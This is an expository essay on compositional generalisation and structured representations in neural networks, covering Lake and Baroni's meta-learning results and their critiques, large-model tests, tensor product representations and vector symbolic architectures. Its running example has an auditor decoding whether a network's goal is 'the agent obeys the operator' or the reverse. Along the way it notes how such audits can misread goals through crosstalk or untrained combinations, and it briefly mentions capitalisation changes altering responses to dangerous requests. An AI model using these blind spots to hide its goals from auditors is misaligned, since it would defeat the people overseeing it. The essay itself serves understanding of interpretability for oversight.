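In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used a standard transformer but changed its training tasks. Their method was meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems, each with its own examples and test questions, so it gets better at learning from examples. They called their version meta-learning for compositionality.

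Each problem used a small invented language in which phrases of nonsense words stood for rows of coloured discs. Four of the words named colours and three were instructions. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means *repeat the preceding colour three times*, then "fep blicket" means three red discs. The network received the example translations and a new phrase as one string, and had to produce the discs for the new phrase. Its weights did not change during the test. In the main evaluation, one colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, and the new phrase combined it with instructions, much as a SCAN test does with "run".

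Lake and Baroni compared people with seven models on the same problems. They found that only the meta-trained network was both systematic and flexible enough to match human generalisation, and they presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. One of the network's several versions learned only from correct translations, while another also learned from people's responses, including their mistakes.

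In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) questioned how new the test languages were. If one ignores which word goes with which colour or instruction, 179 of the 200 validation languages used a combination of instructions that had already occurred among the 100,000 training languages. On its three worst languages, the network answered 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly. In the worst case, it kept treating a word for *twice* as if it meant *thrice*. The word appeared in only one example, which showed a colour repeated *thrice* and then *twice* to give six discs, so anyone who had understood *thrice* from the other examples could have worked out what the word meant.

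Goodale and Mascarenhas ran a more thorough test of the version of the network that had learned only correct translations, which Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the original examples and instructions (*thrice*, *after* and *surround*), generated 100 random new phrases, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was perfect on 51 phrases, sometimes wrong on 24, and always wrong on the other 25.

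The network sometimes failed on instructions very similar to ones it could handle. It could handle "*h* surround *h* after *h* thrice", where *h* is the colour that the examples had shown only alone. But it gave the intended answer in only 46% of cases for "*c* surround *h* after *h* thrice", where *c* is a colour that the examples had combined with instructions. The figure was 62% when *h* was green and 16% when it was yellow, even though nothing in the task distinguishes the colours. Some of the errors fit an alternative reading of the phrase, and counting those answers as correct would raise the overall figure to 70%.

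The network also had trouble with output lengths it had not practised. Every instruction in its training produced between two and eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to "repeat" it once, which means leaving it unchanged. It failed on instructions outside this range even when the answer was among the examples and it only had to copy it. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks without any instruction that produced four discs. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although they had practised shorter and longer outputs.

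This is good evidence that the network had not learned *repeat n times* as a rule in which the number is a replaceable part. It is weaker evidence about how the network compares with people, because nobody has tested people on the new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. That seems likely for repeating a colour once, but less certain for the longer phrases, whose grammar is ambiguous.

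Neither Lake nor Baroni appears to have published a reply. Lake suggested in an email to Goodale and Mascarenhas that they shuffle the examples, in case the original order was causing the trouble. Shuffling raised the share of intended answers on the difficult phrase from 46% to 64%, so the order of the examples affected the result even though it should be irrelevant.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) come closest to a general defence of neural networks in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*. They accept that networks still fail in odd ways, for example when a change in capitalisation alters how a language model responds to a dangerous request. But they argue that networks are closer than ever to people in compositional behaviour, and that people are not perfectly systematic either. In Lake and Baroni's experiments, people relied on rules of thumb that produced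 incorrect translations, and the meta-trained network matched their varied responses better than a purely symbolic model did.

Woydt and colleagues apply a different standard, under which a successful system should consistently avoid unsystematic errors. A network that always took *twice* to mean *thrice* would be wrong in a predictable way, but the errors of a network that is right about green and wrong about yellow are not predictable. Comparing networks with imperfect people is reasonable when the aim is a theory of the human mind. An auditor has more reason to adopt the stricter standard, because an audit is meant to predict what a system will do with a goal that nobody has tested.

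### Larger models

The failures described so far come from small networks trained for a single task, and they may not apply to large language models. Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on their task, and it scored 58%. Results for the frontier models of 2026 on that task, SCAN or COGS are hard to find, and they would be hard to interpret because a test of strong systematicity requires knowing which words appeared in which positions in a model's training data. Vegner and colleagues note that outsiders cannot see the training data of large pre-trained models. They suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks that researchers train themselves.

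Related tests show rapid improvement. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models newly written planning problems, which require finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program. When the researchers replaced all the meaningful names in the problems, so that a model could rely only on their structure, Gemini did worse but stayed competitive with the best programs, which would be unlikely if it only matched familiar wording.

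Rewording can still cause errors. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes problems about which things are in front of or behind others. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewriting them with the converse relation, as in "B is behind A" for "A is in front of B", lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11.2 points. Here the nouns swap places but the facts stay the same, unlike in the running example. In another test, adding irrelevant statements changed many of the smaller GPT-5-mini's answers but barely changed its average score, because 14.8% of the answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right.

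Results on language puzzles are just as uneven. In *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026), GPT-5 scored 18.5% on one category of matching puzzle and 4% on a later stage of the same category, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 16% to 100%. Each figure is an average over only two puzzles, so these changes may be mostly noise. Newer models have replaced all of these and probably do better. Still, the results show that large models can be highly capable with new combinations and remain sensitive to changes that should make no difference.

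### Why neither property implies the other

Even perfect behaviour would not show that a system had parts, since a complete list like the one for the four-sentence language would produce the same behaviour. Such lists are less plausible in larger domains. Vegner and colleagues observe that the training data a learner needs should grow in proportion to the number of concepts if the learner is systematic, and exponentially if it is not. If a network handles far more combinations than its training data could have contained, it isn't using a plain list.

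A network that passes a test of systematicity could still be using something other than reusable parts. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2024 on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but when the researchers forced it to make detours, it produced far fewer valid routes, and the map implied by its choices contained streets that do not exist. Ordinary journeys had not exposed these errors. Fodor and Pylyshyn would reply that any system able to pass a well-designed test, one without such loopholes, must have structured representations. That may be true, but it is very difficult to show that a test has no loopholes.

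The opposite case, structured representations without systematic behaviour, sounds stranger. McCoy and colleagues explain how it could arise with a thought experiment about word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word. Its vectors seemed to have parts. Taking the vector for *king*, subtracting *man* and adding *woman* gave approximately the vector for *queen*. Later researchers questioned how well this holds, but the thought experiment needs only the possibility. With made-up numbers, the pattern might look like this:

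$$\underset{\textit{king}}{(3, 1)} - \underset{\textit{man}}{(1, 1)} + \underset{\textit{woman}}{(1, 4)} = \underset{\textit{queen}}{(3, 4)}$$

Word2vec stores its vectors in a table with one row per word. Nothing in its design makes the rows for related words resemble each other, so any pattern among them comes from training. If the training text had never included the word "queen", the vectors for the other words could still be compositional, but nothing would have moved the row for *queen* toward (3, 4). It might still be at its random starting point, say (–2, 0.5), and the program would fail on that word.

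The same might be true of how a network represents goals. Its vectors for a thousand sentences about who obeys whom could follow a regular pattern, which an auditor could find and use to predict the vector for *the operator obeys the agent*. But if training never shaped the network's response to that combination, the actual vector could be very different from the predicted one, and the auditor's method would miss it or misread it. McCoy and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation of why networks with compositional vectors generalise poorly, and they leave open whether it applies to networks more complex than a table.

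In one experiment, the parts were present but the network did not use them. Vegner and colleagues report that Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on problems that each combined several hidden variables. The researchers could recover the variables from the transformer's activations, but it failed on combinations outside its training range. It succeeded once they added a second network that took the recovered variables as an explicit input.

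An auditor therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether any part of a system's activation vectors means *obeyer*. To find out, the auditor would have to examine the vectors themselves, as researchers have recently begun to do with language models, and would need a definite idea of what such a part would look like in a list of several thousand numbers.

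## Tensor product representations

The tensor product representation (TPR) is one definite proposal for what such a part could look like. It encodes a whole structure, both fillers and roles, in a single vector. Smolensky outlined it in a 1987 conference paper. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) set out the full theory with proofs and said that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Their critique came out in 1988, so he must have seen it before it was published.

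### From roles and fillers to a matrix

A TPR starts with a role decomposition, which describes each structure as a set of filler-role pairs. The obvious roles for the string *aba* are positions, with *a* first, *b* second and *a* third. Another decomposition describes each letter by its neighbours, so that *b* fills the role "between *a* and *a*". A decomposition should give different structures different sets of pairs, but this second one sometimes doesn't. It gives *aaa* and *aaaa* the same set: an *a* at the left edge, an *a* with an *a* on each side, and an *a* at the right edge.

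In the running example, the roles are the obeyer and the obeyed, so a sentence and its passive version get the same vector. If the roles were word positions, the two sentences would get different vectors.

Next, every filler and every role gets a vector of its own. The outer product, written $\otimes$, binds a filler to its role by multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector and arranging the products in a grid. The TPR of a structure $s$ is the sum of these grids over all its pairs:

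$$T(s) = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Let *agent* again be (1, 2) and *operator* (3, 1), and let the obeyer role be (1, 0) and the obeyed role (1, 1). "The agent obeys the operator" is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

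and "the operator obeys the agent" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The plain sum of *agent* and *operator* was (4, 3) for both goals, but these matrices differ because the role and filler vectors are multiplied. Adding them instead would give (6, 4) both times, since the same four vectors go into each total.

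A network can hold the matrix in four units, one for each pairing of a filler number with a role number. Computing the products is harder because it requires units that multiply their inputs, and ordinary units only add them. Smolensky designed small networks with multiplying units to do this. McCoy and colleagues point out that most networks have no built-in tensor product operation, so it is an open question how a trained network would produce a TPR.

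### Getting the fillers back

To find out who obeys, one has to recover a filler from the sum, which is called unbinding. It uses a second set of vectors, one per role. The unbinding vector $u_i$ has a dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) of 1 with the vector of role $i$ and 0 with the vector of every other role in the structure. Mathematicians call these the dual vectors of the roles. Multiplying the TPR by $u_i$ removes every term except one:

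$$\Big(\sum_j f_j \otimes r_j\Big)\,u_i = \sum_j f_j\,(r_j \cdot u_i) = f_i$$

In the example, the unbinding vector is (1, −1) for the obeyer and (0, 1) for the obeyed. Multiplying the first goal's matrix by (1, −1) subtracts the second column from the first, which gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), the vector for the agent.

| Goal | Multiplied by (1, −1) | Multiplied by (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys the operator | (1, 2), agent | (3, 1), operator |
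| The operator obeys the agent | (3, 1), operator | (1, 2), agent |

The unbinding vectors depend only on the roles, so an auditor who had worked out (1, −1) from sentences about clerks and managers could use it on sentences about agents and operators, as long as the network used the same role vectors for both.

Unbinding can also recover a role from its filler. The vector (−0.2, 0.6) has a dot product of 1 with *agent* and 0 with *operator*. Multiplying each goal's matrix on the left by this vector gives (1, 0) for the first goal and (1, 1) for the second, so the agent is the obeyer in the first and the obeyed in the second. If the agent obeyed itself, the result would be the sum of the two role vectors.

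Exact unbinding requires linearly independent roles, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the obeyer role were (2, 0) and the obeyed role (1, 0), no vector would have a dot product of 1 with one and 0 with the other. The two goals would still get different matrices, with (5, 5) and (7, 4) as their first columns and zeros elsewhere, but this is the earlier code that gave the obeyer double weight. The column (5, 5) is twice *agent* plus *operator*, but it is also twice (2, 1) plus (1, 3), so the column alone doesn't determine which pair of vectors produced it.

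Smolensky also considered a shortcut, which he called self-addressing unbinding. It multiplies the TPR by the role's own vector, so nobody has to compute a dual vector. This gives the right filler, apart from its overall size, if the roles are orthogonal (their dot products with one another are 0). Otherwise other fillers leak in, an effect known as crosstalk. When someone unbinds role $i$ this way, the filler of role $j$ appears with a weight, relative to the correct filler, of

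$$\frac{r_j \cdot r_i}{r_i \cdot r_i}$$

For the obeyer role the weight is 1, so both parties contribute equally. Multiplying either matrix by (1, 0) gives its first column, which is (4, 3) for both goals, the same blend as before. An auditor who knew the obeyer's role vector exactly and multiplied by it would conclude that the network represented the two goals identically, although the matrices differ in their second columns.

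The auditor couldn't fix this by studying the obeyer role more closely, because its unbinding vector depends on the other role as well. If the obeyed role were (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), the obeyer's unbinding vector would change from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5). A TPR therefore contains the full structure, but a reader must know all the roles in use to find the unbinding vectors that recover it.

### Local codes as special cases

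Smolensky showed that nearly all the codes earlier network designers had used to represent structures were TPRs with particular choices of vectors. Here is the running example in three versions.

| Version | Agent, operator | Obeyer, obeyed | Agent obeys operator | Operator obeys agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely local | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | rows (1, 0), (0, 1) | rows (0, 1), (1, 0) |
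| Semi-local | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | rows (1, 3), (2, 1) | rows (3, 1), (1, 2) |
| Fully distributed | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | rows (4, 3), (3, 1) | rows (4, 1), (3, 2) |

The purely local version has one unit for each filler in each role. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time this way, with a separate unit for every letter in every position. The semi-local version gives each role its own pool of units, so anyone can read each filler from its column. In the fully distributed version, the first column mixes both fillers.

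In the local version, the unit for *agent-as-obeyer* is the kind of atomic item that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. In the distributed version, *agent-as-obeyer* and *agent-as-obeyed* contain the same vector for *agent*, so the network also has far fewer vectors to learn. With 10,000 nouns and ten roles, a TPR needs 10,010 vectors, while a network with a separate, unrelated vector for each pair would need 100,000. Zhang and McCoy consider the number of atomic pairs hopelessly large for natural language.

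If a network only adds up weighted activities, all three versions behave the same way, with a few qualifications. They differ when the units are non-linear, when the network is damaged or when it has to learn. Distributed roles have an advantage in learning because the network can generalize across similar roles as well as similar fillers.

### Nested goals and the growth of the vector

Some goals contain another proposition, as in "the agent wants the operator to approve the plan". A single level of roles cannot always represent such goals. In "the agent wants the operator to want the plan", two parties fill the role of wanter, and adding their bindings gives (agent + operator) ⊗ wanter, which is the (4, 3) blend again.

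The solution is to use one TPR as a filler in another:

$$\text{agent}\otimes\text{wanter} + (\text{operator}\otimes\text{approver} + \text{plan}\otimes\text{approved})\otimes\text{wanted}$$

Unbinding *wanted* returns the expression in brackets, which is itself the TPR of "the operator approves the plan". Unbinding *approver* from that returns the operator. Multiplying out the brackets gives the term operator ⊗ approver ⊗ wanted, so the operator's complete role is *approver in the thing wanted*.

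In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, Smolensky (2012) builds the roles for whole trees from two vectors, one for the left branch and one for the right. The role of a deeper position is the tensor product of the vectors for the branches leading to it. Terms from different depths have different numbers of dimensions, so the network cannot add them entry by entry and keeps a separate block of numbers for each depth.

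Every extra level multiplies the size of the block by the length of a role vector. If fillers have $n$ numbers and basic roles have $m$, the block at depth $d$ has

$$n \times m^d$$

numbers. With 100 numbers per filler and 10 per role, that is 1,000 for a simple goal, 10,000 for a goal about an action and 100,000 for a goal about someone's goal about an action. A layer of the smallest Llama 2 model has only 4,096 units, fewer than this code would need at the second level.

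In 1990 Smolensky admitted that the growth was "potentially prohibitive" and that someone needed to work out what happens when a network discards some of the units. A few models already did this. Rumelhart and McClelland's network for learning English past tenses, for instance, kept only some of the products for each sound and its two neighbours. Other researchers compress each product back to a fixed size and accept some error, an approach that led to vector symbolic architectures.

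### Graceful saturation

A network with four pools of units, one for each role, can hold four fillers perfectly but cannot hold a fifth. A fully distributed TPR can keep adding pairs to the same units because role vectors can point in any direction. Once there are more roles than each role vector has components, the role vectors can no longer be linearly independent and some information is lost, but every filler still affects the total. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation.

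He estimated how fast it happens for role vectors of equal length that point in random directions in $N$ dimensions, assuming that the network unbinds with the role vectors themselves. The average crosstalk from any one other pair, relative to the correct filler, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(N-1)}}$$

For $N = 100$ this is 8%. The total crosstalk becomes as large as the correct filler at about 13 pairs when $N$ is 100 and about 126 when $N$ is 10,000, so a hundred times as many dimensions allow only about ten times as many pairs. Smolensky thought the estimate very conservative. It adds the errors as if they all pointed the same way, when in practice many would cancel. Exact unbinding allows 100 independent roles in 100 dimensions with no crosstalk, but it needs the dual vectors.

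A different problem arises when a network adds the TPRs of two propositions, and extra dimensions don't solve it. The sum for "the clerk obeys the manager" and "the agent obeys the operator" is identical to the sum for "the clerk obeys the operator" and "the agent obeys the manager", because both contain the same two obeyers and the same two obeyed parties. This is the binding problem at the level of propositions. An auditor who unbound *obeyer* would get a mixture of clerk and agent, and could not tell whom either of them obeys.

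Smolensky noticed the same confusion with pairs of letters, and showed that it disappears if the role includes the partner. The agent then fills the role *obeyer of the operator*, which is itself a product, and the whole goal becomes agent ⊗ operator ⊗ obeys, a larger vector. Starting from a relation between two things, without roles and fillers, gives the same vector, and Smolensky concluded that the two ways of describing a structure are equivalent.

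### Why the raw numbers show no pattern

A trained network has no reason to lay out its activations as a tidy grid of products. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a more general form, the linearly transformed TPR:

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here vec writes the grid out as a list, row by row. The matrix $W$ can stretch, rotate or resize the list, and the fixed vector $b$ shifts it. For a small example, take

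$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&2\\0&2&-1&1\\1&0&1&-1\\-1&1&2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\\0\\-3\end{pmatrix}$$

"The agent obeys the operator" was (4, 3, 3, 1) as a list and becomes (4, 2, 6, 2). "The operator obeys the agent" was (4, 1, 3, 2) and becomes (8, −1, 5, 0).

Nobody could tell by looking at (4, 2, 6, 2) that it involves an agent or an obeyer, and no single entry stands for either. The information is all still there, though. The expression

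$$0.3h_1 - 0.2h_2 + 0.4h_3 - 0.3h_4 - 1.6$$

gives 1 for the first goal and 3 for the second, which are the first numbers of *agent* and *operator*, so it correctly reads off part of the obeyer. A similar expression gives the other number. Later layers of a network, which also work with weighted sums, could use such expressions as easily as they could use the original grid.

The geometry also stays regular. Changing who is obeyed from the operator to the agent adds (2, −4, −2, 2) to the vector, whether the agent or the operator is the one obeying. An auditor could discover this by comparing the vectors for many sentences, but not by studying a single vector.

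$W$ is reversible in this example, but it may not be in a real network, because the activation vector can be much shorter than the TPR. Zhang and McCoy worked with small networks whose activation vectors had 256 numbers, and modelled these vectors with TPRs of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. Reversing $W$ to recover 4,096 numbers from 256 has no unique solution, but they found that a standard technique for such problems often recovered a usable TPR if they tuned it carefully. They suggest that the TPRs may occupy only a small part of the space available to them, but say they have no principled explanation of why the technique works.

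### Smolensky's answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn

Smolensky replied that a network's distributed representations can have constituents, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had denied. The vector for the goal "the agent obeys the operator" is a sum in which agent ⊗ obeyer is one term. The vector for *agent* also occurs in the goal "the operator obeys the agent", bound to the other role, and a fixed operation recovers it from either goal's vector.

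A TPR also goes some way toward explaining systematicity. In the language with the four sentences *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*, the vectors satisfy

$$T(bRa) = T(aRa) + T(bRb) - T(aRb)$$

because both sides contain the same bindings once the others cancel. A list of three sentences says nothing about the fourth, but three of these TPRs determine the fourth completely. A network that can bind both names to both roles already has everything it needs to represent all four. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, relies on Smolensky's model to argue that connectionists can account for systematic representations without implementing a classical architecture.

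Smolensky, too, rejected the conclusion that networks are at best implementations of symbolic systems. He wrote that a network that merely implemented a symbolic program might be faster and more tolerant of hardware faults, but would be just as brittle as the program. He wanted networks to represent symbolic structures but process them by letting many units satisfy many soft constraints at once.

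His 2012 paper makes this more precise. It proves that a single matrix multiplication can carry out any function composed of basic operations on trees, such as extracting a branch or joining two trees. One such function exchanges the two branches of a tree. In the running example, the corresponding operation swaps the obeyer and the obeyed:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

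The same matrix swaps any two parties. A classical machine would find each symbol and move it, but no step in the matrix multiplication picks out the agent or the operator. A symbolic description therefore gives the input and output correctly but doesn't describe the process in between. Smolensky concluded that symbols are real enough to explain what a network computes, but that the computation itself operates on numbers that have no conceptual meaning individually.

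Smolensky holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realise them only approximately, a view McCoy and colleagues call limitivism. This puts him between Fodor and Pylyshyn on one side and, on the other, the eliminativists, who think theories of the mind can do without symbols.

The mathematics proves that a network *could* represent role-swapped goals with shared, recoverable parts, which refutes the claim that no network can. It doesn't explain why minds or trained networks would use such a code. Stipulating that they do adds an assumption like the ones Aizawa objected to on both sides of the debate. In 1990 Smolensky doubted that the learning methods of the day were powerful enough for networks to learn how to represent language, and he and Charles Dolan had to design TPRs into the system they built to test the idea. Fodor and McLaughlin made the more basic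 objection that the network only ever contains the sum, so the terms added to produce it may not be there to cause anything.

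## Vector symbolic architectures

Tensor product representations grow with every level of nesting, so in the 1990s several researchers compressed each product back to the size of its input vectors. The word "agent", a goal, and a goal about that goal then all take up the same number of units. Gayler named this family of methods vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2003).

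Every vector symbolic architecture (VSA) has a multiplication-like operation that binds two vectors and an addition-like operation that combines the bound pairs. According to *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), which builds a version of the programming language Lisp out of such vectors, the binding operation must also have an approximate inverse, which takes a bound vector and one of its inputs and returns a vector that resembles the other input. Designers usually choose the vectors for the basic items at random, because two random high-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly orthogonal.

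### Three codes

The TPRs of the two role-swapped goals were

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

One way to compress the matrices is to add the entries along each diagonal, which gives (4 + 1, 3 + 3) = (5, 6) for the first goal and (4 + 2, 1 + 3) = (6, 4) for the second. Another is to keep only the main diagonal, which gives (4, 1) and (4, 2). Either way, the result has two numbers, like the vectors for *agent* and *operator*, and the two goals still have different vectors. But many other matrices would also give (5, 6), so the compression loses information.

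Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, used the first method. The operation is circular convolution, which adds the entries of the outer product along diagonals that continue at the opposite edge of the grid:

$$(f \circ r)_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} f_k\, r_{(j-k) \bmod n}$$

To unbind a role, one convolves the result with a rearranged copy of the role vector, $r^*$, in which the first entry stays put and the rest run backwards. For example, $(r_0, r_1, r_2, r_3)$ becomes $(r_0, r_3, r_2, r_1)$. This works because of what happens when $r$ and $r^*$ meet. The first entry of $r^* \circ r$ is the sum of the squares of $r$'s entries, and the others are sums of products of entries that have nothing to do with each other. If the entries are random, with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, the first comes out near 1 and the rest near 0. Convolving with (1, 0, …, 0) leaves a vector unchanged,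 so

$$r^* \circ (r \circ f) = (r^* \circ r) \circ f \approx f$$

Most vectors also have an exact inverse, but it usually amplifies the noise from other bound pairs, so Plate preferred the approximate one.

A sentence's vector is the same size as a word's, so it can be a filler in another sentence. But convolution gives the same result in either order, so in nested sentences the agent of the object can be confused with the object of the agent. Giving each verb its own roles, such as *eater* and *seer*, removes most of the confusion. Scrambling the two inputs in different ways before convolving them makes the operation sensitive to order.

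Plate tested the code on six sentences, using vectors of 512 numbers. "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" had a similarity (dot product) of 0.33, compared with about 1 for a sentence and itself. "John saw the fish" and "John saw Mark" scored 0.71, so sharing one filler in the same role raised the similarity more than sharing both fillers in swapped roles.

The second method, keeping the diagonal, means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. *Multiplicative Binding, Representation Operators & Analogy* (Gayler, 1998) introduced it in a code now called multiply-add-permute. In the most common version, every entry is +1 or −1. Multiplying such a vector by itself gives all ones, so binding and unbinding are the same operation.

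This convenience causes trouble with nesting. In "the agent wants the operator to want the plan", the plan is the thing wanted inside the thing wanted, and

$$\text{plan} \circ \text{wanted} \circ \text{wanted} = \text{plan}$$

The roles cancel and leave the plan bound to no role. The third operation, permutation, prevents this by shuffling the entries of a vector in a fixed way, written $\rho$. The product $\rho(\text{wanted}) \circ \text{wanted}$ does not cancel, and reversing the shuffle restores the original vector. Permutation can also mark position in a sequence, with one shuffle for the second item, two for the third and so on.

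In *Fully Distributed Representation*, Kanerva (1997) used vectors of 10,000 zeros and ones, which he called binary spatter codes. Binding is exclusive-or, which gives 1 wherever the two vectors differ and is its own inverse. A majority vote at each position combines several bound pairs, and a random vector breaks ties. Writing +1 for 0 and −1 for 1 turns exclusive-or into multiplication, so the scheme is multiply-add-permute with the sum rounded back to two values.

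| Code | Binding | Unbinding | Marking order and nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holographic reduced representations | Circular convolution | Convolution with the reversed role, approximate | Whole vectors as fillers; separate roles for each verb, or scrambled inputs |
| Multiply-add-permute | Entry-by-entry multiplication | The same operation | Permutation |
| Binary spatter codes | Exclusive-or | The same operation | Whole vectors as fillers; permutation where order matters |

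### The running example in eight entries

Multiply-add-permute is simple enough to work through by hand. Take these vectors, with + for +1 and − for −1:

| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| Obeyer role | (+, +, +, +, −, −, −, −) |
| Obeyed role | (+, −, +, −, +, −, +, −) |
| Agent | (+, +, −, −, +, +, −, −) |
| Operator | (+, −, −, +, +, −, −, +) |

For "the agent obeys the operator", agent ∘ obeyer is (+, +, −, −, −, −, +, +) and operator ∘ obeyed is (+, +, −, −, +, +, −, −). Their sum is (2, 2, −2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The same steps for "the operator obeys the agent" give (2, −2, −2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0).

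To find out who obeys, we multiply the goal's vector by the obeyer role and score each candidate by its dot product with the result. Here the multiplication changes nothing, because the role is + in the first four places and the goal is 0 in the others. For the first goal, *agent* scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 and *operator* scores 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 = 0. For the second goal, the scores are reversed.

Suppose the network also has a vector for *regulator*, which happens to be (+, +, −, −, −, −, +, +). In the first goal, *regulator* also scores 8 as the obeyer, the highest possible score. Someone whose list of candidates included *regulator* but not *agent* would conclude with full confidence that the regulator obeys the operator.

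The false reading comes from crosstalk. Unbinding the obeyer role gives

$$\text{obeyer} \circ (\text{agent} \circ \text{obeyer} + \text{operator} \circ \text{obeyed}) = \text{agent} + \text{obeyer} \circ \text{obeyed} \circ \text{operator}$$

and the last term is exactly the vector for *regulator*. Nothing in the sum marks one term as the answer and the other as noise. Eight entries leave little room to avoid such coincidences. Even operator ∘ obeyed, in the sum above, is identical to *agent*.

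### Clean-up memory

Unbinding therefore has to end with a lookup in a clean-up memory, which stores the vectors of all possible answers. The system compares the noisy result with each stored vector and returns the most similar one, or reports that none is close. Kanerva notes that products such as obeyer ∘ obeyed ∘ operator are not normally in this memory, so they act as harmless noise. If one of them is in the memory, as *regulator* was, the system treats it as a possible answer.

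In Plate's simulation, unbinding the eater from "Mark ate the fish" produced a vector with a similarity of 0.62 to Mark, 0.47 to John and 0.41 to Paul. John and Paul scored well because their vectors shared the features *being* and *person* with Mark's. Plate calculated that a randomly generated set of vectors would give the right answer with a probability of at least 99.6% if the memory held three other people, and 98.4% if it held a hundred others.

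Nested sentences were harder. When Plate extracted the eater directly from "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", Mark scored only 0.27, against 0.23 for Paul. Extracting the inner sentence first and cleaning it up restored the larger margin, but this took an extra step and required the memory to contain the whole inner sentence.

Longer vectors make accidental matches rare. In a two-role code with random entries of +1 and −1, the correct filler and the crosstalk cancel to 0 at each position with probability 1/2, in which case every candidate scores the same. Otherwise, a random candidate matches the correct filler with probability 1/2. It therefore scores as well as the correct filler at each position with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and ties with it over all $D$ positions with probability $(3/4)^D$.

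| Entries | Chance that a random candidate ties | Expected ties among 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 16 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 32 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 64 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 |

Kanerva (2009) argues in *Hyperdimensional Computing* that useful properties like this one come from having many dimensions and hardly depend on whether the entries are bits or real numbers. But the table covers only random candidates. A candidate whose vector equals obeyer ∘ obeyed ∘ operator will tie with the agent however long the vectors are. Picking vectors at random will almost never produce such a candidate, but training doesn't pick them at random, so someone would have to check a trained network for one.

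### How much fits in one vector

Crosstalk grows with the number of bound pairs. In a ±1 code with $m$ pairs and $D$ entries, the correct filler scores $D$ on average, and a wrong one scores 0 on average with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Dm}$. The gap is therefore $\sqrt{D/m}$ standard deviations, so doubling the vector length makes room for about twice as many pairs. Smolensky's estimate for TPRs was more pessimistic because it did not account for random errors cancelling out.

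*A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* gives a general formula for the chance of retrieving the right item from a memory of $N$ items. In simplified notation it is

$$p_{\text{correct}} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} h(x)\,R(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $h(x)$ is the probability density of the right item scoring $x$, and $R(x)$ is the probability that a given wrong item scores less than $x$. All $N-1$ wrong items have to score less, hence the exponent. The formula closely predicted simulations of three VSAs that stored sequences in vectors of 256 entries. It comes from *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018), which applies the same analysis to a class of recurrent networks with random input weights, including ones that gradually forget.

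For holographic reduced representations, Plate found that the number of entries needed is approximately

$$n = 4.5\,(k + 0.7)\,\ln\frac{m}{30q^4}$$

where $k$ is now the number of pairs, $m$ the number of candidate items and $q$ the chance of at least one error in identifying all the pairs. With a 1% chance of error this gives:

| Pairs | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 270 entries | about 350 |
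| 3 | about 370 | about 480 |
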